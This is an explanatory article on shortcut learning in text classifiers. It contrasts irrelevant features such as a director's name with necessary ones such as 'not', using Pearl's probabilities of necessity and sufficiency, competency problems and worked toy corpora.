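# When relying on a single feature is a failure: shortcut learning and dependence on necessary features

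## What separates a shortcut from a feature the model needs?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to learn decision rules that work on data like their training data but fail when conditions change. Research on it deals mostly with classification, where a model assigns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, a label from a fixed list. Developers train the model on correctly labelled examples, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. A feature is any property of an input that the model can respond to, such as the presence of a word or the colour of a background. Training favours features that predict the label in the training examples, and some of those features predict it only because of how the examples were collected.

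A model's heavy dependence on one feature is not a fault in itself, because a competent reader also depends on words like "not".

Most of the evidence comes from two language tasks. In one, sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a text, often a film review, expresses a positive or negative opinion. The simplest classifiers count how often each word appears in the text, multiply each count by a weight learned from the training examples, and add up the results, so "masterpiece" pushes the total toward positive and "boring" pushes it toward negative.

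In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. This premise entails that at least three people are on the dock, leaves open whether she sells the sticks to support her family, and contradicts the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

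### Grass, hospital tokens and elephant skin

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many odd failures together as shortcut learning. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grassland missed cows on a beach, because they had learned to use grass as a predictor of "cow". A system for finding pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using that hospital's pneumonia rate.

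In a simpler demonstration of their own, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than random guessing.

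Geirhos and colleagues build their definition from such cases by narrowing down the set of possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on fresh examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary benchmark tests. A shortcut is a rule that works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. An ordinary test score therefore cannot expose a shortcut. In the star-and-moon pictures, rules based on shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all pass the ordinary test.

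Grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow, so an ideal classifier would give it no weight. Texture, another example from Geirhos and colleagues, is different. Standard image networks classify objects largely by texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". But texture does help distinguish elephants from cats, and a network that discarded it would lose good evidence. Geirhos and colleagues say that using texture becomes a problem when the network ignores shape entirely.

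### Guessing the answer from half the question

Two years earlier, Gururangan and colleagues had trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from two natural language inference (NLI) datasets. For SNLI, a Stanford collection of some 550,000 pairs, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. MultiNLI, its successor with more varied text, was built in a similar way. Because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than guessing. Theirs got 67% of SNLI right, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% of MultiNLI, against 35%.

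In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypothesis alone for ten datasets, and on six of them the models clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. They also found individual words that predicted the label. In their SNLI count, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, every time in a contradiction, and 84% of the hypotheses containing "no" were contradictions. "Sleeping" isn't a negation, but it predicted contradiction nearly as well, because a person who is asleep is not doing whatever the premise describes.

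This is probably because workers wanted a quick way to write a false sentence, and denying the premise is about the quickest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a premise about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". Language models given the same task leave even stronger clues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained BERT, an older language model often adapted for classification, on the resulting hypotheses alone. It reached 86% to 96% accuracy, against 72% on the human-written hypotheses. In Mistral's data, 94% of the hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions.

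Gururangan and colleagues thought we could learn a good deal about models that do see the premise from the hypothesis-only classifier's results. They split the test examples into those the classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), and ran three strong NLI systems of the day on both. The best of them scored 93% on the easy part of SNLI and 73% on the hard part. That gap suggests that the system also relied on cues in the hypothesis, though the hard examples may be hard for other reasons too.

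Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the point more directly. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model had solved and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models that saw both sentences could predict the new label, even though the hypothesis still favored the old one. A broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and dataset. So a giveaway word in the data makes a shortcut possible, but showing that a given model uses it requires separate evidence.

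### A director's name and the word "not"

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) opens with the word "spielberg" as an example of a spurious feature. Many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so a simple sentiment classifier gives his name a positive weight and may then misread reviews of a bad film he makes. Wang and Culotta consider a word's link to the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. They look for closely matching sentences without the word and check whether the label differs. For example, a sentence praising a film made "under the direction of spielberg" matches one that names somebody called Kevin instead. Both sentences are positive, which suggests that the link between "spielberg" and the label is spurious.

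Negation words are also treated as a shortcut in NLI. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a version of MultiNLI in which the "spurious attribute" is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples are entailments with such a word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automatic system for finding and removing shortcuts, and it counts negation in NLI among them because it is "logically independent of the inference relation". It treats sentiment words differently because they are what the sentiment task measures.

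Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object to grouping the word "not" in an NLI example with a director's name in a review. In their example, the premise describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the hypothesis, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If "not" is hidden, readers can't determine the label without knowing which word was there, whereas they can still tell that a glowing review is positive when the director's name is hidden.

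Ravuru and Srivastava still have a point. A negated hypothesis can just as well follow from its premise, for instance when the premise contains the same negation, so "not" by itself should be little help in predicting the label. But it can still affect the label. If a staircase lamp has a switch on each floor, you can't tell from the lower switch alone whether the lamp is on, but flipping that switch always changes the lamp. Similarly, once the premise and the rest of the hypothesis are fixed, adding or removing "not" often changes the label.

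A director's name is thus an irrelevant feature, one whose change never or rarely changes the correct label. "Not" is a necessary feature: changing it would often change the correct label in examples that contain it, though it does not settle the label alone. (Joshi and colleagues make this precise with two probabilities, one of necessity and one of sufficiency.)

Other definitions draw the line elsewhere, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It defines the opposite of a shortcut, a "core feature", as one whose value two inputs share exactly when they share a label. The word "not" doesn't qualify, because it occurs in both positive and negative sentences. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024)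 instead calls a correlation spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the task. For example, the water behind a bird is relevant to sorting birds by habitat but not to sorting them by bodily characteristics. By that standard, "not" seems relevant to both language tasks, but neither definition settles how a model should use the word.

### Three rules for 1,000 sentences

The difference is easier to see in an invented corpus of 1,000 short sentences about films. Each sentence has one adjective, "good" or "bad", and some have "not" in front of it. Three rules could be used to label the sentences. The first uses only the adjective. The second labels every sentence with "not" as negative and otherwise uses the adjective. The third combines the two words as a reader would.

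| Sentence contains | Number | Correct label | Ignore "not" | "Not" is always negative | Combine the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 560 | positive | right | right | right |
| "not good" | 140 | negative | wrong | right | right |
| "bad" | 240 | negative | right | right | right |
| "not bad" | 60 | positive | wrong | wrong | right |
| Score | 1,000 | | 80% | 94% | 100% |

The rule that ignores "not" gets all 200 sentences with "not" wrong. The 94% rule uses the word too crudely. It works for "not good" and fails on every "not bad", but there are so few "not bad" sentences that this lowers its overall score by only six points. If the two negated groups traded sizes, giving 60 sentences with "not good" and 140 with "not bad", the crude rule would drop to 86%, while the other two rules' scores would not change. The crude rule is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues,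 since it does well only as long as the mix of sentences stays roughly the same.

Suppose a developer treats "not" as one should treat "Spielberg" and requires that removing the word never change the model's answer. Only the rule that ignores "not" passes, and it has the lowest score of the three. The correct rule changes its answer in all 200 sentences when "not" is removed, as it should, because the correct label changes too. The crude rule changes its answer in the 140 "not good" sentences but still answers "negative" in the other 60. It gets those 60 wrong because it ignores "bad".

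The proportions are invented, but real reviews follow a similar general pattern. In *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, Aithal and Tan (2021) examined reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, products and research papers. Negation was more common in the negative reviews, where it came before positive words ("not great") far more often than before negative ones. Real reviews are messier, since only about one in seven negations in the negative reviews came directly before a positive or negative word, and a sentence like "I will not return" contains no such word.

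Negators also don't always reverse the sentiment of the word they modify. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports similar sentiment scores for "good" (0.556) and "better" (0.486), but "never good" scores −0.542 and "never better" scores 0.666. A rule that simply flipped the adjective's sentiment would get all of the 1,000 sentences right but would get "never better" wrong.

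### When dependence does harm

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should depend on a necessary feature, and that this dependence becomes harmful when the model ignores the other features it needs. They give the example of a model that predicts negative sentiment whenever "not" is present, as the 94% rule does. Their conclusion conflicts with an earlier view that any single word's correlation with the label is spurious, but it is consistent with what Geirhos and colleagues wrote about texture and shape.

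They name two causes. One is confounding, in which a common cause, such as the data writers' habits, makes "not" correlate with a label more strongly than the word's own effect would, so the model relies on it too much. The other is an unlearned interaction, in which the model fails to learn how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation. This can happen even in data free of confounding.

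## What does it mean to call a feature necessary or sufficient?

Joshi and colleagues sort features by asking two questions about hypothetical edits. If a text contains a feature, would replacing that feature change the correct label? If a text lacks both the feature and the label, would adding the feature produce the label? The computer scientist Judea Pearl had defined a probability for each question in *Probabilities of causation* (Pearl, 1999), but he was considering quite different disputes, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's death.

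### The label a text would have had

Whether a feature is necessary and whether it is sufficient both depend on a counterfactual label, the correct label a text would have if one feature were different and the rest stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues write this label as Y(X = x), where X is the feature and x is its assigned value. For example, "The film is not good" has the label "negative", and its counterfactual label without "not" is "positive".

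Setting a feature to a value is different from observing that it has that value. In an example of Pearl's, someone who sees a lawn sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season. Pearl marks the second case with the operator "do", so P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after someone sets x. Similarly, seeing Spielberg's name in a review suggests that the review is positive, but adding his name to a review doesn't make it more positive.

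Someone has to decide the counterfactual label. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021), whose notation Joshi and colleagues adopted, assumes that annotators label an image purely by what they see in it. For text, the equivalent is a careful reader who labels the edited version. This works even for SNLI, where workers received the label first and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, because a reader can still judge an edited pair.

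### Two formulas and a grid

Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) of a feature x for a label y is

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

The part after the bar limits the question to examples that have both the feature and the label. The part before it is the event that the label would no longer be y if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from examples that have neither:

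PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Pearl starts there because PS should measure a cause's capacity to produce an effect, and nothing can produce an effect that is already present.

Joshi and colleagues apply the formulas to one text at a time, holding the rest of the text (the context) fixed. The same word can then have a different PN in different places. "Not" usually has a high PN for contradiction, but they give an exception in which the premise has a happy woman and the hypothesis has her angrily remarking "This will not work!" The contradiction comes from "angrily", and it survives without "not". A film title, which normally has no effect, can have a high PN in a review that puts another film "on a similar level as Titanic". To get one figure per feature, they average over the contexts c in which the feature and the label occur together:

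PN(x, y) = sum over c of PN(x, y | c) × P(c | x, y)

They average PS in the same way, over contexts that have neither.

They then define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as 1 − PS. By this definition, a feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in every context. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost anything in language, and suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high. The grid below combines the two probabilities. Its left column has their examples, and its right column illustrates their non-spurious features with a sentence they mention, "the movie is brilliant".

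| | Low PS (spurious) | High PS (not spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Low PN | Irrelevant features: a director's name, a film title, "!!" at the end of a sentence | "The movie is brilliant" in a review that praises the film throughout |
| High PN | Necessary features: "not", lexical overlap | "The movie is brilliant" in a review with no other opinion in it |

### The doctor, the actor and the guard

The formula for PN contains the expression "X ≠ x", which doesn't specify what value the feature takes instead. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, but a word could be replaced by any of thousands of others.

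Joshi and colleagues show why this matters with lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Their premise, "The doctor was paid by the actor", entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" and contains every word of it. Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and makes the label neutral. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" lowers the overlap by the same amount, but the hypothesis still follows.

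If those four edits were equally likely, the PN of overlap in this example would be 0.75. If an editor made only changes that preserve the meaning, the PN would be 0. Joshi and colleagues define the replacement as a random word that fits the context, so PN is an average over possible replacements, weighted by likelihood. A random word is seldom a synonym, and they conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. The PN of "not" also depends on the replacement, because the label changes if "also" replaces it and usually stays the same if "never" does.

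Still, overlap seems a less clear case of a necessary feature than "not". Deleting "not" leaves every other word alone, but changing the overlap requires changing the words themselves, and in the three neutral examples the new words changed the meaning. "The performer gave the physician his fee" shares little with the premise except "the", yet it says nearly the same thing as the original hypothesis. The high PN of overlap therefore depends heavily on replacing words at random.

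### Necessary only where it occurs

In logic, a necessary condition for a negative label would be present in every negative text. "Not" doesn't meet that definition, because 240 of the 380 negative sentences in the invented corpus of 1,000 film sentences use the word "bad" instead. PN describes the other 140, the "not good" sentences, where the label depends on "not". Pearl makes the same point about causes in general: necessity concerns a specific event, whereas sufficiency concerns the tendency of one kind of event to produce another.

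A feature can also matter a great deal and have a PN of zero. Pearl describes a firing squad of two riflemen who both shoot when the captain gives the order. Neither shot is necessary for the prisoner's death, because the other would have killed him anyway, but each is sufficient. Reviews are often redundant in the same way. A reviewer might call the plot a mess in one sentence and mention in another that she walked out after an hour. The review stays negative if only one of those sentences is deleted.

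The word "not" fits the philosophical term "INUS condition" quite well. Mackie (1965) proposed INUS conditions in *Causes and Conditions* as an alternative to the idea that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for its effect, in which he found many difficulties. An INUS condition is an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient (University of Idaho, *INUS Analysis of Causation*, 2004). In the corpus, "not" is insufficient for a negative label because "not bad" is positive. It is a necessary part of "not good", which is sufficient for a negative label but unnecessary, because "bad" without "not" also produces one.

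### Sufficient for both labels

In Mackie's terms, "not" is an insufficient part of a sufficient whole. Joshi and colleagues also classify it as having a low probability of sufficiency (PS), but applying their formula to the corpus gives a different answer.

As expected, PN is 1. The sentences with both "not" and a negative label are the 140 with "not good", and deleting "not" makes all of them positive. For PS, the relevant sentences are the 560 "good" sentences, which have no "not" and are not negative. Adding "not" makes all of them negative, so PS is also 1, and the spuriousness of "not" is zero.

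Yet "not" doesn't determine the label. "Good" appears in 70% of the corpus's sentences with "not" and 70% of those without it, so if someone put "not" into every sentence, 70% would be negative. In symbols, P(negative | do(not)) = 0.70.

The two figures differ because PS covers only sentences that aren't already negative. It therefore excludes the 240 "bad" sentences, which "not" would turn positive. PS for the positive label uses only those 240 sentences, and it is also 1. By this measure, "not" is fully sufficient for both "negative" and "positive", even though it can't determine the label by itself.

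Pearl's paper uses an example with this structure to make a different point. A gambler bets on a fair coin and wins by guessing correctly. Betting heads has a PN and a PS of 1 for winning, because after a win on heads, a bet on tails would have lost, and after a loss on tails, a bet on heads would have won. The chance of winning with heads is still one half.

A feature's PS depends on how it combines with its partner. Pearl mentions oxygen as a necessary condition that poorly explains a fire. If a fire breaks out only when both oxygen and a spark are present, adding oxygen to a room starts a fire only if there is a spark, so the PS of oxygen is the chance of a spark. Here PS agrees with the plain sense of "not enough alone". By contrast, the word "not" reverses whatever label the sentence would otherwise have, like one of the two switches on a staircase lamp, and a pure reversal always has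 a PS of 1.

Joshi and colleagues' definition of spuriousness may be too strict for most features, as they say, but it is too lenient for a pure reversal. In one of their artificial tasks, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols of a sequence match or the symbol 2 is present, but not both. They use the symbol 2 as a spurious feature with a high PN, because removing it flips the label. But adding it anywhere after the first two places also flips the label, so its PS is 1 and its spuriousness, by their definition, is zero.

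Their argument that overlap is not fully sufficient has a similar problem. They point out that many pairs with high overlap are not entailments. This shows that overlap doesn't determine the label, but it doesn't by itself show that PS is below 1. For example, the corpus has 60 positive sentences with "not", yet the PS of "not" for "negative" is 1. The inference would be sound if increasing the overlap could never turn an entailment into a non-entailment.

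A simple repair is to keep PN and read "not sufficient" as P(y | do(x)) being well below 1. One could also report how often adding the feature would remove an existing label. In the corpus, adding "not" or "negative" would always remove it.

In real texts, PS is lower for other reasons, which makes the problem harder to see. Adding one "not" will rarely turn ten sentences of praise into a negative review, and the word may appear in a sentence that expresses no opinion. (PN falls too, since a long negative review usually contains other complaints.) In NLI, much of the reduction in PS comes from the third label, neutral. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis makes it a contradiction, but a neutral hypothesis stays neutral. A premise that leaves open whether a woman sells bamboo sticks to support her family also leaves open whether she does not. If entailments and neutral pairs are equally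 common among the examples without "not", the PS of "not" for contradiction is about one half, even when it always negates the whole sentence. So Joshi and colleagues are probably right that "not" has a fairly low PS in real data, but this is not evidence of the interaction that makes the word insufficient.

### The same counts, a different PN

PN can't, in general, be calculated from a table of how often each word occurs with each label, as Pearl's coin shows. Suppose the bookie ignores the bet and pays out at random half the time. The gambler still wins half of all bets on heads and half of all bets on tails, so no number of recorded bets could distinguish this bookie from the original one. But the bet now makes no difference, so PN and PS are both 0 instead of 1.

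Pearl gives a formula that does work from counts, on two conditions. The first is that there is no confounding. The second is monotonicity, which means that the feature can turn the label on but can never turn it off. Then

PN = ( P(y | x) − P(y | not x) ) / P(y | x)

Epidemiologists call this the excess risk ratio. Pearl applies it to leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah, downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. If radiation never saved a child, the PN of high exposure is about 0.375, meaning that a child who died after high exposure would have had a 37.5% chance of surviving without it. The PS, by the matching formula, is only 0.00016, because few children would have developed leukemia even with high exposure. The monotonicity assumption is open to doubt. Pearl cites an objection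 by Robins and Greenland that radiation, which doctors use to treat cancer, could conceivably have helped some people.

With negation there is no doubt that monotonicity is false, because "not" reverses labels in both directions. The corpus meets the first condition, since "good" is equally common with and without "not", so the formula can be tried on it. Of the sentences with "not", 70% are negative, against 30% of the others, which gives (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.57. The true PN is 1. The figure of 0.57 would be correct for another corpus with identical counts, in which "not" only ever turns labels negative:

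| | Film corpus, where "not" reverses labels | Imaginary corpus, where "not" only makes labels negative |
|---|---|---|
| Negative only with "not" | 70% | 40% |
| Negative only without "not" | 30% | 0% |
| Negative either way | 0% | 30% |
| Positive either way | 0% | 30% |
| Share negative when "not" is present | 70% | 70% |
| Share negative when "not" is absent | 30% | 30% |
| PN of "not" for "negative" | 1 | 0.57 |

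Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification*, derived limits on PN that can be calculated from the counts without assuming monotonicity. If there is no confounding, the lower limit is Pearl's formula, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The upper limit is the smaller of P(y | x) and P(not y | not x), divided by P(y | x). For the film corpus, the limits are 0.4 / 0.7 and 0.7 / 0.7, so PN is between 0.57 and 1.

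The lower limit follows from the table. If 30% of sentences are negative without "not", then at most 30% can be negative both with and without it. At least 40 of the 70 percentage points must therefore come from sentences that are negative only with the word. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow the limits without further assumptions or data.

Adding observational data to trial data can greatly improve an estimate of PN. In Tian and Pearl's invented court case, a drug kills 16 in 1,000 patients in a randomised trial, against 14 in 1,000 without the drug, so the formula gives a PN of 0.125. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. If half the population took the drug, the non-users who died make up 14 in 1,000 of everyone, which is the total death rate the trial predicts if nobody took it. This means that none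 of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, so the PN for a user who died is 1.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) showed that measuring the right third variable can also narrow the limits. In the film corpus, that variable is the adjective. Among "good" sentences, all those with "not" are negative and none without it are, so Tian and Pearl's limits meet at 1. No "not bad" sentence is negative, so nothing is left to estimate. Pearl shows that the counts are also enough if one knows that a feature acts by pure reversal. Later work has mostly extended this approach. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for causes with more than two values, which is usual with words. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens Tian and Pearl's bounds using incomplete knowledge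 of what causes what.

### Filling in the blank

We can read a sentence with "not" and then again without it, so we can observe both outcomes. This is an advantage over medicine, where a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe both.

Joshi and colleagues used this to estimate PN directly. They hid the feature in an example and had RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to guess missing words, fill the gap with something different. Then they labelled the new example themselves and checked whether the label had changed. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation.

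These figures support the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features, but they are rough. Joshi and colleagues used a random sample of only 20 examples, so if each figure comes from 20, the gap between negation and overlap is two examples. The figures also depend on which words RoBERTa substitutes. For the same sentences, a model that often replaced "not" with "never" would produce a lower PN than one that replaced it with "also".

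They report no such estimate for PS, which is harder to measure because adding "not" to a sentence, unlike removing it, requires choosing where to put it. The position can change the meaning, as in "Not all the actors were good" and "All the actors were not good", and a careless choice may make the sentence ungrammatical.

The main drawback is that a person has to read every edited example. A classifier could label them with less work, but if it had learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, its labels would contain the error under investigation. Joshi and colleagues consider domain knowledge enough in many cases. For example, we know without an experiment that two exclamation marks don't make a hypothesis neutral. Such judgments are less reliable for a feature like overlap, where the answer depends on the replacements.

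### Training on necessity and sufficiency

Wang and Jordan wanted a network to learn an internal representation (the list of numbers into which it condenses an input) made up of good features, and they used PN and PS to define "good". A feature with a high PS is non-spurious. For example, adding a dog's face to a picture makes it a picture of a dog, whereas adding grass does not. A feature with a high PN is efficient, meaning it contains nothing superfluous. "Dog's face and four legs" is inefficient, because removing a leg removes the feature but leaves a dog.

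To get both properties at once, they use the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the chance that the label would be y with the feature and something else without it. Their training method, CAUSAL-REP, can't calculate PNS from ordinary data, so it maximises a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(y | do(x)) − P(y | do(not x))

The two sides are equal only under monotonicity. For "not" and "negative" in the film corpus, PNS is 0.7 and the bound is 0.4. The difference of 0.3 is the share of "bad" sentences, where "not" makes the label positive and so offsets part of its effect in "good" sentences. If there were equal numbers of "good" and "bad" sentences, the bound would be zero, and training on it would assign no value to "not" even though the word changes the label in every sentence.

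CAUSAL-REP partly avoids this problem because it scores each feature while holding the others fixed. With the adjective fixed at "good", the bound for "not" rises to 1. But the method has to estimate the probabilities in that bound with a fitted model, and Wang and Jordan's worked example uses a linear model, which adds up the features' effects. Such a model would assign "not" a single average effect and miss the reversal, unless the representation already contained "not good" as a separate feature.

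Their experiments don't test this case. In one simulation, apart from random noise, the label is on only when two features are both present, as with oxygen and a spark. In another experiment, networks learned to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in pictures where the digit's colour, red or green, was correlated with the answer. CAUSAL-REP performed much better than an ordinary network when that correlation changed. But colour is irrelevant to reading digits, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle a necessary feature.

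Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, brought PNS to language. They first train BERT as usual, while pushing the numbers in its last layer to be independent of one another. Then they retrain only that layer. For each example they set one number at a time to zero, observe how the prediction changes, and reward the model for a high lower bound on PNS. Combined with a reweighting of the training examples, this beat comparable methods on most of four text datasets, MultiNLI among them. (Their bound as printed subtracts the probability that the answer is not y after the deletion. The standard bound subtracts the probability that it is still y, so this is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it would reward features whose removal makes no difference.)

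Their PN and PS differ somewhat from those of Joshi and colleagues. Theirs are based on how the model's own answer changes when part of its representation is missing, not on how a reader labels an edited text. They therefore measure what the model depends on rather than what the correct label depends on. Spielberg's name could have a high PNS for a classifier that had learned to rely on it, because deleting the name would change the classifier's answer, even though it would not change a reader's.

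## Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Joshi and colleagues were partly answering this simpler view, under which the difference between "Spielberg" and "not" hardly matters.

Their reason is that context can change what any word contributes. "Amazing" usually goes with praise, but a writer can negate it or use it sarcastically, so a competent speaker wouldn't classify a review from that word alone. If a model can classify reviews that way, they argue, it has learned something about how people wrote the data and nothing about how words combine into meaning.

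They turned this into a definition. A competency problem is a task in which no single feature, taken alone, makes one label more likely than another. With two labels, that means

P(y | x) = 0.5 for every feature x

and with the three labels of NLI, each label has a probability of one third whichever word is present. The name comes from "competence" in linguistics, and refers here to people's ability to understand essentially any well-formed sentence.

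Many researchers already held this view of NLI, where it would be odd if the word "cat" helped to predict a contradiction. The view is more surprising for sentiment, because film reviews with the word "amazing" really are more likely to be positive. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and agree that someone who just wants an accurate review classifier should use the word. But they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding. If a model can score well without an ability, its score is poor evidence of that ability, even if the correlation it used is a natural one. Under their standard, dataset builders also don't have to decide word by word which correlations are legitimate.

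### How a slight preference becomes an artifact

To show how hard it is to collect such data, Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a habit of rejecting examples. Suppose a person draws examples from an ideal source, in which "amazing" is equally common under both labels. Whenever an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Gardner and colleagues don't believe that people literally do this, only that the outcome is similar.

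Of every 200 examples with "amazing" that the person draws, 100 are positive and 100 are negative. The person keeps all the positive ones and 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share settles at 1 / (2 − r), which is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more examples in the same way therefore doesn't bring it to 0.5 unless r = 0.

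They call a word an artifact if its labels depart from an even split by more than chance can plausibly explain. Their test uses the standard formula

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. For two labels, a word counts as an artifact if p̂ is above 1/2 + z\*/(2√n), where z\* is the chosen cutoff.

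Testing tens of thousands of words at once with few false alarms requires a cutoff of about 5. To pass it, a word that occurs 100 times needs 75% of its examples to have the same label, whereas a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. A person with a very slight bias, r = 0.1, produces a share of 52.6%, which is far below the cutoff for 100 occurrences but just passes it for 10,000. The test therefore finds more artifacts in larger datasets, even if their words are no more skewed. When Gardner and colleagues kept a random 24% of the data in SNLI, they found far fewer artifacts. A word that counts as an artifact by this test can also be a very weak predictor of the label.

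They tested about 28,000 words across all of SNLI and found a very large number of artifacts. Some were extreme and already familiar, such as "nobody", but the strongest statistical evidence for the neutral label came from "for" and "to", which are only slightly skewed toward it but extremely common. Earlier researchers had ranked words only by the strength of the association, so they missed words like these.

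Gardner and colleagues checked whether models had learned the artifacts. They tested a model trained on SNLI and one trained on RTE, another entailment dataset, by giving them single-word inputs, with each word used once as the premise and once as the hypothesis. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the most evidence of an association to the 50 with the least. The SNLI model gave the label a higher probability for the associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, probably because RTE has about a hundredth as much data, though the two models also differed.

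They warn that such inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the words in context. This seems an important limit, because someone forced to guess from the word "nobody" alone would do well to choose the label it usually appears with, and might still read whole sentences correctly.

Their theory also implies that edits meant to repair a dataset need to flip the label about half the time. Suppose 67% of the examples with "amazing" are positive. If the editors change other words and always flip the label, only 33% of the edited examples with "amazing" will be positive, which is just as uneven. In one set of edits to yes-or-no questions, the median rate of label flips was 43%, and nearly all the artifacts disappeared. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the new reviews were about as skewed as the old ones. The derivation assumes that edits to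 different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for language, so they offer it only as a guideline.

Researchers still use the test to vet benchmarks. *ToMATO* (2025) presents a benchmark for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are artifacts, compared with 3.34%, 4.49% and 6.04% for three other benchmarks. But the cutoff was only 1.96 in either direction, which about 5% of reasonably common words would pass by chance. Words also pass more easily the more often they occur, so each figure depends on the benchmark's size as well as its bias.

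### Pizza, sushi and "isn't"

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied that words can become correlated with labels for several reasons, only some of which should worry us. He used a toy grammar in which every sentence consists of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza isn't delicious". The sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective, not the food.

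Three numbers control how often each kind of sentence occurs. The first, α, sets how strongly the food correlates with the sentiment. Half of the sentences are about pizza and half are about sushi, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of the pizza sentences are positive. If α is 0.5, 75% of pizza sentences are positive, compared with 25% of sushi sentences.

The other two numbers describe the use of negation. β₊ is the share of positive sentences that use plain wording ("is delicious"), and the rest negate a negative adjective ("isn't disappointing"). β₋ is the share of negative sentences that use plain wording ("is disappointing"), and the rest negate a positive adjective ("isn't delicious").

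The table applies his grammar to invented values. Its last three columns give the percentage of sentences containing each word that are positive. "Delicious" stands for all positive adjectives. A word is uninformative if its figure is 50%.

| α | β₊ | β₋ | "pizza" | "isn't" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
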